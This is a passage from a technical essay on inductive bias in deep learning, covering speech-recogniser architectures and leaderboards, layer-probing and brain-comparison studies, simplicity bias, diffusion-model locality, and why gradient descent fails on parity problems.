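|---|---|---|
| Full Conformer | 2.1% | 4.3% |
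| Simpler non-linear function | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Convolution removed from every block | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| One feed-forward layer per block in place of two half-weighted ones | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary position codes in place of relative ones | 2.4% | 5.6% |

This is the most direct test of architectural bias in speech, because the data stayed the same. Removing the convolution raised the error rate by 0.4 points on the harder recordings and hardly at all on the clean ones. Gulati and colleagues call the convolution the most important difference from a transformer, but on these figures the last step raised the error rate more, by 0.6 points.

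Relative position codes also build in an assumption about time, because they make attention depend on how far apart two moments are and not on when they occur. A pattern that starts a second later is therefore treated the same way. The convolution and the relative codes together account for 1.0 of the 1.3 points between the Conformer and the transformer, which supports the data-saving reading fairly well, though the effect is small in absolute terms. The relative codes were removed after the convolution, when the blocks had no convolution left to mark which moments were close together, so the codes may have contributed more than they would have alongside it. The first stage of the network remained convolutional throughout.

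The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) does well on sounds without using convolution. It cuts a spectrogram into patches, as a ViT does with a photograph. As Holla recounts, there was too little labelled audio to train it well, so its designers started from the weights of a ViT trained on images. This raised its score on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, from 0.366 to 0.459, where 1 is perfect. The improvement is some of the best evidence that photographs and spectrograms share structure. It also shows that a network can learn a suitable bias from images and use it on sound.

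### What the leaderboard can and cannot decide

Since 2023 the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard has compared speech recognisers on the same recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its state on 27 March 2026, when it covered 86 systems. A recogniser's **encoder** processes the sound and its decoder produces the text. FastConformer is a faster version of the Conformer, and an "LLM" decoder is a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

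| System | Encoder | Decoder | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | FastConformer | Transformer | 5.42% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | FastConformer | LLM | 5.63% |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | Custom | LLM | 5.76% |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | Whisper, trained further | LLM | 6.62% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | FastConformer | CTC | 7.40% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Whisper | Transformer | 7.44% |
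| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | FastConformer | CTC | 8.96% |

Four of the six most accurate systems had Conformer-type encoders, and one, Qwen3 ASR, had a custom encoder. Zoom had not disclosed the design of the sixth. The best Conformer-type system beat Whisper Large v3 by two points, but at least three differences other than the Conformer's convolutions could produce a gap of that size.

One difference between recognisers is the decoder. Systems with FastConformer encoders have word error rates from 5.42% to 8.96%, a wider spread than the gap between the leader and Whisper. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) decoder labels each moment of sound separately and then merges repeated labels, ignoring the words it has already produced. The best system with a CTC decoder ranked only 34th, and its 7.40% is practically a tie with Whisper. In its commentary *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025),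 Hugging Face, which hosts the rankings, credited the language-model decoders with a significant boost in accuracy.

Recognisers also differ in how many languages they cover. Whisper transcribes 99, while many of its rivals transcribe only a few. When NVIDIA extended its Canary 1B model from 4 languages to 25, the model's English word error rate rose from 6.50% to 7.15%, although the type of encoder stayed the same. On German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, Voxtral Small, whose encoder is derived from Whisper, had an error rate of 3.70%, and Cohere Transcribe had one of 3.83%.

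Some of the Conformers' lead may also be an artefact of the fit between their training data and the test. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (August 2026), Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird examined 11 open models on recordings whose official transcripts contain mistakes. In one speech to the European Parliament, the speaker audibly begins with "Thank you", but the transcript and six of the models omitted it. At least four of those six have Conformer-type encoders, whereas Whisper Large v3 transcribed the words correctly. When a synthetic voice unconnected with the Parliament read the same sentence, all 11 models included "Thank you". The six could therefore recognise the words, but had learned to write what that benchmark's transcripts usually contain. Across the flagged mistakes, the models that behaved this way reproduced the wrong transcript 18 to 30% of the time, and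 those with the lowest published error rates did so most often.

Private test recordings reduce this problem. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes sets of scripted and conversational speech that two data companies supplied and model developers cannot see. Appen (2026), one of the suppliers, reported in May that IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B led the public ranking at 5.33%, while Qwen3 ASR 1.7B, whose encoder is not classed as a Conformer, led on the private recordings at 8.46%.

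The public ranking has changed as well. Edge0's *ARK-ASR-3B* reached 5.04% with a Whisper-style encoder and a Qwen language model as its decoder. That average leaves out one of the easier test sets. Cohere's March model scores 5.84% over the same recordings, so the lead is larger than it looks. A Whisper-style encoder can therefore beat a Conformer on the public test. OpenVoiceOS's *ARK-ASR-3B ONNX* describes one change from Whisper: the encoder uses rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two moments. Replacing Whisper's fixed position codes is the kind of change that made the most difference in the Conformer ablation.

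*Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Transcribe 2, which Cohere released in December 2026, scores 4.39%. It ranks first among open models and third overall, behind two commercial services. The same article gives 6.26% for the March model, which had earlier scored 5.42%, so figures from different months are not comparable. On a separate index, StepFun's StepAudio 3 reached 1.7% in September, according to *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

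The leaderboard shows that several designs with different amounts of built-in convolution reach similar accuracy when each has plenty of data. The small 2020 ablation is still better evidence of the effect of convolution, because the leaderboard's 86 systems differ in many other ways too.

### What the layers encode

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, looked for the hierarchy of speech inside wav2vec 2.0. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly with each other. One set was a layer's activity, and the other was a property of the sound, such as its spectrogram, its phonemes or the word spoken.

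The early layers matched the spectrogram best. Phonemes became easier to recover further up, followed by words and some aspects of their meaning. The network had been trained without transcripts, so it had learned these levels by predicting hidden stretches of sound. In the last layers the order reversed and the activity became more like the input again, presumably because the training task was to identify pieces of the input. Further training on transcripts largely removed this reversal. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) extends the method to many more models and to tests such as finding the boundaries between words.

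These results fit the third premise of the matching explanation, that deep networks favour functions with the structure of natural signals. But the transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0 have no preference for nearby moments, so the order from sound to phoneme to word in those layers came more from depth and the training task than from convolution.

Architecture might still affect where in the network each property appears. In *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026) compared 17 transformer encoders with 7 Conformers on more than 50,000 utterances. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activity, on every layer and recorded the depth at which probes for each property worked best.

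| Property | Transformers: depth of best layer | Conformers: depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and other acoustic features | 22% | 23% |
| Speaker's gender | 28% | 16% |
| Phoneme | 49% | 21% |
| Accent | 57% | 35% |
| Length of the utterance | 53% | 70% |

Roll and colleagues conclude that the two architectures reach similar accuracy by different strategies, with Conformers categorising sounds early and transformers combining phoneme, accent and duration in deeper layers. If they are right, inductive bias would shape how a network solves the task without determining its accuracy.

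The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest, because 12 of the 17 transformers are versions of Whisper. The Whisper models' phoneme peaks average 57% of the network's depth. Four of the other five, HuBERT Large, HuBERT XLarge, wav2vec 2.0 Large and WavLM Large, trained mainly on speech without transcripts, and their peaks average 17%, slightly earlier than the Conformers'. The fifth, Phi-4, peaks at 90%, but Srivastav and colleagues list its encoder as a Conformer. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between a transformer and a Conformer that both trained by the wav2vec 2.0 method. Their phoneme peaks are at 1% and 6%. On this measure, the difference seems to have more to do with Whisper's training than with architecture.

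Those very early peaks are also hard to reconcile with the analyses of Pasad and colleagues, who found phonetic information strongest well above the first layers. The two methods may be measuring different things. A probe can establish only that a property can be read from a layer, not that the network uses it.

### Comparisons with auditory cortex

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior*, extended the comparisons with visual cortex to hearing. They trained a CNN to recognise words and musical genres in background noise, using an input similar to a spectrogram but modelled on the inner ear. The kinds of noise that made words hard for people to recognise also made them hard for the network. The network's layers predicted brain scans of people listening to 165 natural sounds better than a standard model of auditory cortex built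 from hand-designed filters did. Intermediate layers best predicted responses in primary auditory cortex, where the cortex first processes sound, and deeper layers best predicted responses in the areas around it.

Convolution doesn't seem to produce this match. In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain with self-supervised learning*, Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) compared wav2vec 2.0, which is mostly a transformer, with brain scans of 412 people listening to stories. After training on only 600 hours of speech without transcripts, the network's layers again lined up with the order of the brain areas. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses and exhibit correspondence between model stages and brain regions*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested a wide range of models. Most predicted brain responses better than the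 hand-designed filters did, but some excellent engineering systems did much worse. Training conditions mattered, since networks that had learned to recognise speech in noise predicted brain responses better than those that had learned from clean speech.

Networks that make good predictions can still differ greatly from people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a late layer of a network as a natural sound did. People usually could not recognise the artificial sound. The same happened with images. Comparisons with the cortex therefore have the same weakness here as in vision, because a network can match the cortex layer by layer and still be insensitive to differences that people hear at once.

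### How much of this is perception?

Speech recognition depends on knowing which words are likely as well as on perceiving sounds. The wav2vec 2.0 experiments show how much this knowledge can contribute. Baevski and colleagues trained their largest network on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts, then on only ten minutes of transcribed speech. They measured its WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings with and without a separate language model trained on text.

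| Transcribed speech | No language model | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2% | 4.8% |
| 960 hours | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The word error rate of 4.8% from ten minutes of transcripts depended heavily on a language model, although it is usually credited to learning from raw sound. Without the language model, the same network got two words in five wrong. Many of these errors were phonetic spellings, such as "wil" for "will", so in one sense the network had identified the sounds correctly but had not learned English spelling. With 960 hours of transcripts, it had learned most of that spelling, and the language model removed less than a fifth of the remaining errors. The network in the second row may still have relied on likely word sequences, since it could have learned many of those from the transcripts too.

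Modern recognisers build knowledge of what people say into the decoder, where it is harder to separate out. Lebryk and colleagues exposed some of it by silencing the numbers in recordings. A system that transcribed only the audio would leave a gap, but on LibriSpeech some of the highest-scoring models wrote the exact missing number in roughly 30 to 40% of cases. In a parliamentary speech about a draft budget, one model supplied the silenced year, 2011. Models recovered the numbers less often on newly collected recordings, so some of their success came from familiarity with the benchmark rather than general knowledge of what people say.

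Word error rate (WER) can hide differences between recognisers because it counts every word equally, including those that are easy to guess. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested recognisers on 300 workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and command-line options. Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, which has a FastConformer encoder, both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper got 87.3% of the paths, numbers and options right and Parakeet got 78.8%.

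One could reply that people also guess from context. In Richard Warren's experiments from 1970, listeners heard a sentence in which a cough had replaced one of the phonemes, and nearly all of them reported hearing the missing sound. In other experiments, people recognised only about half of the words cut from ordinary conversation when they heard each one alone. If human perception includes guessing from context, it seems unfair not to call it perception when a machine does the same.

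That is a reasonable point about the word "perception", but it doesn't help the matching explanation. The explanation appeals to the structure of raw signals, and knowledge of likely words comes from text, which has no frequencies, formants or neighbouring pressures. Part of the accuracy of a recogniser with a language-model decoder therefore comes from deep learning's success with sequences of symbols. This is awkward for the contrast reading, in which speech is one of the two clearest cases of deep learning doing well because its input is sensory. The best-known result from ten minutes of transcripts depends heavily on a language model trained only on text.

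## Other sources of bias: the training data and a preference for simple functions

A speech recogniser with a language-model decoder learns likely word sequences from text, though nobody builds them in. Vision networks might learn locality and equivariance from photographs in the same way, in which case the architecture would explain less of their success. A more radical possibility is that most of the networks' success comes from a general preference for simple functions that isn't specific to images or sound.

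### Local filters in a fully connected network

An MLP can represent any CNN, but ordinary training on photographs doesn't turn it into one. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) built artificial images from which an MLP learns some of a CNN's structure.

Each image was a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers began with Gaussian noise in which nearby pixels have similar values, then passed every pixel through an S-shaped function that pushes it towards one of two extremes. This produced light and dark blotches with sharp edges. Pixels stayed similar over about twice the distance in one class of images as in the other. A network with 100 hidden units learned to tell the classes apart with over 98% accuracy.

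After training, about half the units had weights close to zero everywhere except in one small region, and these regions were scattered across the image. The other half had learned wave-like patterns that covered the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local a unit was with the ratio Σw⁴/(Σw²)², which is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the local units' weights closely resembled the filters of a CNN trained on the same data.

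To find the cause, the researchers trained the same network on blurry Gaussian images with exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became local. Averages and pairwise correlations determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so these images lacked only structure that involves three or more pixels at once. Sharp edges, which are common in photographs, are structure of this kind.

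However, Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million training images for a version with images of only 400 pixels, 800 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. A network can learn part of the bias that convolution builds in, but this experiment gives no reason to think that a small dataset would be enough.

Real photographs can have a similar effect when the training method favors simple networks. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) trained fully connected networks with a procedure that pushes unneeded weights to zero, on the principle that the best network is the one with the shortest description. The networks developed local connections and reached 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.4% for the best MLP that Bachmann and colleagues trained without extra photographs. A preference for short descriptions, which isn't specific to images, therefore recovered some of the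 structure that engineers had built into convolutional networks by hand.

### A constraint that matters most at the start

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, asked when during training a network needs convolution. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10, stopped it at various points and wrote its filters out as full weight matrices. Then they lifted the constraint and continued training. Every zero could now change, and every copy of a shared weight could go its own way.

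The CNN reached about 72% accuracy, while an ordinary fully connected network of the same shape reached between 55% and 57.5%. A fully connected network that started from the weights of an untrained CNN reached 62.5%. It had never trained as a CNN, so its advantage came entirely from the pattern of zeros and repeated weights it started with. Networks that trained as CNNs for about 20 passes through the data before becoming fully connected finished slightly above the CNN.

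The freed networks also stayed close to convolution. Weights outside the original filters never made up more than 8% of the total size of the weight vector, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the constraint mainly steers early training towards a region of good solutions that gradient descent rarely finds without it.

Extra training can't easily explain the whole improvement. The freed networks had 100 more passes through the data at a tenth of the CNN's learning rate, and a lower rate often improves accuracy by itself, but networks freed at the very end had the same extra training and gained almost nothing. The experiment supports the data-saving interpretation, but it also shows that convolution doesn't have to be "built in" as a permanent constraint. A network can get much of the benefit from starting with convolution, even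 if later training can change that structure.

### Equivariance in trained networks

CNNs are only approximately equivariant in practice, as Azulay and Weiss found, and other networks can learn to be. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 image classifiers, including CNNs, ViTs and designs based on MLPs. Their measure uses a very small shift. If T_t moves an image by a distance t, they calculate how quickly

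T_t⁻¹ f(T_t x)

changes as t increases from zero. Here f is the network, or one of its layers, and T_t⁻¹ moves the output back again. The rate is zero if f is perfectly equivariant. A category score has no position to move back, so for a complete classifier the calculation measures invariance.

More accurate networks had smaller errors on this measure. Among networks of equal accuracy, there was no significant difference between CNNs and other networks, and some transformers were more equivariant than CNNs. More accurate networks also had smaller errors when the image was rotated or slanted, changes that ordinary convolution does not accommodate. Larger models, more training data and better training methods all reduced the error more than adding Zhang's blurring to CNNs did. Some of the helpful training methods, such as blending two images together, have no obvious connection with shifts.

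CNNs lose their initial advantage in shift equivariance partly because of the non-linear functions between layers. Replacing negative numbers with zero puts sharp corners into a smooth signal, and these contain finer detail than the grid of pixels can record. The detail appears instead as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. This pattern moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. Transformers have similar layers and the same problem. They also lose equivariance when they cut the image into patches.

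Learned equivariance has limits. All the networks were less equivariant on new images than on their training images, and less still on medical images unlike anything in ImageNet, but the drop was about as large for CNNs as for ViTs. On handwritten digits turned to random angles, a pre-trained transformer had an error rate of 1.14% after further training on the task. That was lower than four of the six networks designed to handle rotation, whose error rates ranged from 0.68% to 2.28%.

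Equivariance probably contributes to accuracy, though a correlation across 410 networks can't establish causation. These results also show that a network without convolutions can learn equivariance from its training.

### Video from a child's point of view

Most of these networks trained on large, curated collections of photographs, often with altered copies. These images are quite different from what a child sees. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on video from cameras worn by three young children. The networks learned without labels, using general-purpose objectives, yet developed useful representations of high-level visual categories.

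In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023; journal version 2024), Orhan and Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from a single child. On recognition tasks, their best networks performed on average about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet.

The phrase "without strong inductive biases" needs qualification. The 2020 network was a small CNN, and even a general-purpose objective can contain visual assumptions, such as that successive frames usually show the same thing. The studies are better evidence against the need for innate knowledge of particular categories than against the need for locality or weight sharing.

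### Why image generators don't copy their training images

In a dispute about diffusion models, the two sources of bias are competing explanations. These models learn to recover a clean image from a noisy one. For a finite training set, the best possible solution is known exactly. It outputs an average of the training images, with each image x_i weighted in proportion to exp(−‖x − √α·x_i‖²/2σ²), where x is the noisy input, σ² is the amount of noise and √α is a scaling factor.

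Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 10 and 12 from the input. The nearer image gets 73% of the weight when σ² is 1 and 99.995% when σ² is 0.1. The output therefore becomes a copy of a training image as the noise disappears. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must depart in some useful way from the exact solution to their training objective.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute this to locality and equivariance. They worked out the best solution for a model in which each pixel depends only on the patch around it, not on its position in the image. Each patch moves towards a similar patch from anywhere in any training image, so the output is a mosaic of training patches. If the training set contains one all-black and one all-white image, the exact solution without these constraints can produce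 only those two images. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local model can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

Kamb and Ganguli generated images from the same starting noise with their equations and with trained CNNs, then compared the results. On each of four image collections, the theory accounted for a median of at least 90% of the variation (r² ≥ 0.90) for the network it predicted best. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, each pixel depends on a patch only about five pixels wide, which is too small to show how many legs the trousers already have.

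But the researchers had to measure the right patch size from trained networks. The match was weaker for a network with attention, where the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying solution. One CNN trained on centred faces behaved as if it had information about position, so it was not equivariant.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the locality comes from the images. Their main tool is the Wiener filter, the best way to remove noise using only weighted sums. For example, an image might have two pixels, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and noise with a variance of 1 added to each. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the best estimate of each is 0.5 times its own noisy value. If their correlation is 0.9, the best estimate is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times the other's.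 When the noise variance is only 0.01, these weights become 0.95 and 0.04.

The filter becomes local on varied photographs because the correlated pixels are mostly close together, even though distance isn't built into it. It also uses a smaller area of the image as the noise falls, much as Kamb and Ganguli had measured in trained networks. On centred faces, it depends on distant pixels too, because one eye is informative about the other, and the trained networks showed the same long-range dependence. By editing the training images too subtly for people to notice, Lukoianov and colleagues could then create almost any pattern of dependence they chose. This is the best evidence for their view, because they changed only the data.

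The simple filter also predicted a trained network's outputs better than the earlier formulas did. The best predictions came from putting data-derived patterns of dependence into Kamb and Ganguli's equations, so the two accounts are partly complementary. In the revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues say the architecture's primary role is to capture the locality already in the data.

Still, data statistics can't be the whole explanation, because the solution that copies training images fits the same data better. Something else must lead networks to a smoother rule that also works between the training images, and a weighted sum is one of the simplest such rules.

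### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The usual argument against a general-purpose bias is the no-free-lunch theorem. In David Wolpert's version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible problems with two labels.

For example, three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of six combinations and must predict the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways, all equally common among the possible problems. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so it averages one out of two.

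This confirms the first premise of the matching explanation, that learning requires a bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that it doesn't also show that each field needs its own bias, although people often think it does. Their reason is that the average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern.

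Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets by far more than that, so real problems are very unlike a random sample of possible ones. If real problems tend to be simple, a single bias towards simplicity could help with all of them.

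### Networks that can memorise but don't have to

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard vision networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly, although the labels had no relation to the images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also classified new photographs well. Louis (2025) asks in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* why such networks learn instead of just memorising.

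Convolution doesn't prevent memorisation. Any bias these networks have must therefore be a preference among the solutions they can represent, and theories based only on how much a learner could fit will not account for it.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows that deep networks aren't the only models that can fit pure noise and still describe structured data sensibly. A polynomial with powers up to 150 can do both if higher powers carry a larger penalty. It then uses high powers only when low ones aren't enough to fit the data.

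### Two kinds of simplicity

One candidate for the networks' preference is **spectral bias**, which Rahaman and colleagues described in 2019. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the slowly varying part of a function before the rapidly varying part. In very wide networks, the error in each component shrinks roughly as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is larger for slower variation. If λ is 1 for one component and 0.01 for another, the second still has 95% of its initial error when the first has 1%. In a related result, Ingrosso and Goldt's network used pairwise correlations first and more complicated statistics later.

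Spectral bias alone can't explain much about vision. It amounts to assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a learner that assumes only this is still subject to the curse of dimensionality.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a different preference, which exists before training. They set a small network's weights at random many times and recorded which function it computed each time. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 2^128 possible functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Some functions came up repeatedly, and most of these were simple.

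A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it outputs "yes" when wx + b is positive and "no" otherwise, where x is 0 or 1 and w and b are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Of the four possible functions, "always yes" and "always no" each have probability 3/8, while the two that depend on x each have probability 1/8, because b affects both outputs and tends to make them agree.

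Goldblum and colleagues found the same tendency in untrained versions of the language model GPT-2, which were exponentially more likely to generate repetitive strings of ten symbols than complicated ones. Training on text strengthened this preference.

Researchers disagree about how much the training algorithm contributes to generalisation. According to the review *Deep learning* (2021), the algorithm determines which perfectly fitting solution a network reaches. Wilson replies that drawing weights at random until some happen to fit can generalise about as well as gradient descent, so the solutions that generalise well must greatly outnumber those that don't. That method is infeasible for large networks, so it is hard to know whether the result holds at the scale of modern vision systems.

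### Tables disguised as pictures

If vision networks have a general bias towards simplicity, it should help them with data that have no visual structure. Goldblum and colleagues converted each row of several tables, including records of airline delays, into an image, with one pixel for each column's value. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so locality and weight sharing probably hindered the networks. Small CNNs trained on these images still predicted the labels well.

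To test whether simplicity was responsible, the researchers compressed the trained networks and applied a theorem that limits the error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the network's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. Suppose a network trained on 100,000 rows compresses to 8,000 bits. With 95% confidence, its error on new rows is at most 17 percentage points above its training error. A network that had memorised 100,000 random yes-or-no labels would need about 100,000 bits, and the limit would be 59 points, which guarantees nothing. For the real tables, the limit came close to the error that the researchers measured.

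This is good evidence that a CNN's biases are useful well beyond images. It doesn't show that a CNN is the best choice for tabular data, or that a preference for simple functions explains why CNNs beat MLPs on photographs.

What counts as simple also depends on the architecture. The calculation takes the architecture as given and counts only what the network has learned. The convolutional layer described earlier takes 1,728 weights to specify, while an MLP needs over 201 million for the same function, unless its description exploits the repetition. The general bias toward simple functions is therefore not entirely separate from the visual one. Goldblum and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that architectures themselves take little code to describe. A nearly state-of-the-art vision network fits into 280 characters. A learner that searched through short programs would soon come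 across convolution, but an MLP trained by gradient descent does not search this way.

### Preferences instead of prohibitions

Wilson concludes that designers should use **soft inductive biases**, which favour some solutions without excluding any. Convolution is a hard bias because it makes a layer use the same weights at every position. A soft version would let the weights differ but penalise differences between them.

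Suppose two learners are given the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The first can use only straight lines, so it must predict 3 at x = 3. The second can use powers up to x³, with a penalty of 10 times the squared coefficient of x, plus 100 times that of x² and 1,000 times that of x³. The line y = x has a penalty of 10, while the curve through the same points that predicts 9 has a penalty of 1,990. The lowest-penalty curve through all three points predicts about 2.94, so with few data the two learners nearly agree. But if the next point turns out to be (3, 9), only the second learner can fit all four points.

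In Wilson's experiments, a polynomial of this kind matched or beat both a simple polynomial and an unrestricted one at every training set size. Wilson also cites networks with a soft preference for symmetry, which performed as well as networks with the symmetry built in when the symmetry was exact, and clearly better when it was only approximate.

Goldblum and colleagues tried something similar with real vision networks. They combined the scores of a small CNN and a larger ViT, with a penalty for relying on the ViT. The combination did well on small datasets, where the CNN was better, and on ImageNet, where the ViT was better. These results favour soft biases over hard ones, but the last example still prefers a CNN, and that preference is a visual assumption even when it is soft.

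### If a general bias does most of the work

Even if networks prefer simple functions, the view that a CNN's architecture reduces the data it needs would largely stand. CNNs and MLPs both have this preference, yet a small CNN makes far fewer errors than the best MLP trained on the same photographs, so something more specific must account for the difference. The preference for simplicity may explain why networks generalise at all, while locality and weight sharing affect how many photographs they need.

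There is less support for the claim that the bias is necessary, at least if it has to be in the architecture. Networks can learn local filters and equivariance from suitable data, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that starting a network as a convolutional one provides some of the benefit without requiring it to stay convolutional.

A preference for short descriptions weakens the contrast reading the most. It should help with a grammar or a rule of algebra as much as with a photograph, so it gives no reason to expect deep learning to do better at perception. Wilson points out that the field has moved from specialised networks for each kind of data towards transformers for nearly everything, as one would expect if much of the useful bias were general.

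But simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense can't be quite what networks favour. A program for parity takes one line, yet gradient descent can fail to learn parity from examples alone. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers also fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure. A defender of the contrast reading could argue that symbolic tasks are more often like parity, which is short to state but gives a learner no partial clues to follow. That might be true, but the explanation would then rest on how much each part of the input reveals about the answer, not on a match between the network and the structure of sensory signals.

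## Symbolic rules and tables: data without sensory structure

The fifth premise of the matching explanation is that deep learning's success should fade where data lack the structure of images and sounds. Tables and symbolic rules are good tests of this premise. Tables have no locality, since no column of a spreadsheet is inherently "near" another. Symbolic rules often build large expressions from small ones, as pictures build objects from parts, but they lack most of the other features that make pictures forgiving of errors.

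### What rules demand

A rule such as "to do something twice, do it and then do it again" applies to any action, including one the learner has just heard of. The "something" is a variable, so a learner that has the rule doesn't need a separate example for each action. Recognising images seldom requires this kind of generalisation. A network that has seen thousands of cats needs to recognise other cats, which resemble the ones it has seen.

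Small differences also matter more under symbolic rules. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels change, and the vision networks least sensitive to slight deformations were also the most accurate. But 7 × 8 + 2 is 58, while 7 × 8 × 2 is 112, so a learner that treated the two expressions as nearly the same would get at least one of them badly wrong. Errors also accumulate over many steps. If each step of a calculation is right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the answer, a 100-step calculation is right only 37% of the time.

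### Thirty bits and no partial clues

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, is the extreme case. Suppose someone sees 29 of 30 random bits and counts 14 ones. The label is "even" if the hidden bit is 0 and "odd" if it is 1, and the two are equally likely. The 29 bits therefore reveal nothing about the label, whereas someone who sees 29/30 of a photograph can nearly always tell whether it shows a cat.

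Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used a harder version in which only an unknown subset of the bits counts. They trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any such rule. The network learned more slowly as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits it did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

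The reason lies in how little the gradient depends on the rule. With a squared error, the gradient for a weight contains only one term that involves the labels: the average, over all inputs, of the label multiplied by the amount the network's output would change if the weight changed. This term measures how well one pattern (the change in output) correlates with another (the correct rule). Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are completely uncorrelated, and no single pattern can correlate strongly with many rules that are uncorrelated with each other. If G² bounds the average squared size of the change in output, the squared correlations with all the rules add up to at most G². There are 2^d rules for d bits, so on average each gets at most

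G² / 2^d

For 30 bits, 2^d is about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the rule is typically no more than G/32,768. Averaging over n random examples leaves sampling noise of roughly G/√n, so detecting that part in a single step would take about a billion examples.

This bound holds for every architecture, and extra layers or units don't help. The data contain enough information to find the rule. Each labelled string gives an equation about which bits count, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and with 40 random strings a few lines of ordinary code can solve the equations more than 99.9% of the time. The obstacle is gradient descent, which has to improve a guess a little at a time, while in this problem all wrong guesses are equally bad.

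The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if all of them do, the task can be learned by a recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time and carries a running result forward. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a nearly constant gradient doesn't strictly prove failure, because an algorithm could in principle recover the rule from tiny differences in the error. The paper also conjectures that gradient descent could learn random parities if the starting weights were chosen carefully enough.

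A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bears more directly on the fifth premise, because its inputs are pictures. Each example is a set of k small images, each containing one straight line that slopes up or down. The label depends on whether the number of lines sloping one way is odd or even. A CNN scores each image and a second network combines the scores. When the researchers trained the system only on the final label, it learned much more slowly as k grew, and eventually not at all in 20,000 steps. When they also trained the CNN on which way each line sloped, 2,500 steps were enough. The images had the same local structure in both cases, and that structure suits a CNN. So gradient descent can fail even on sensory input if getting only some of the slopes right doesn't help predict the label.

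### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

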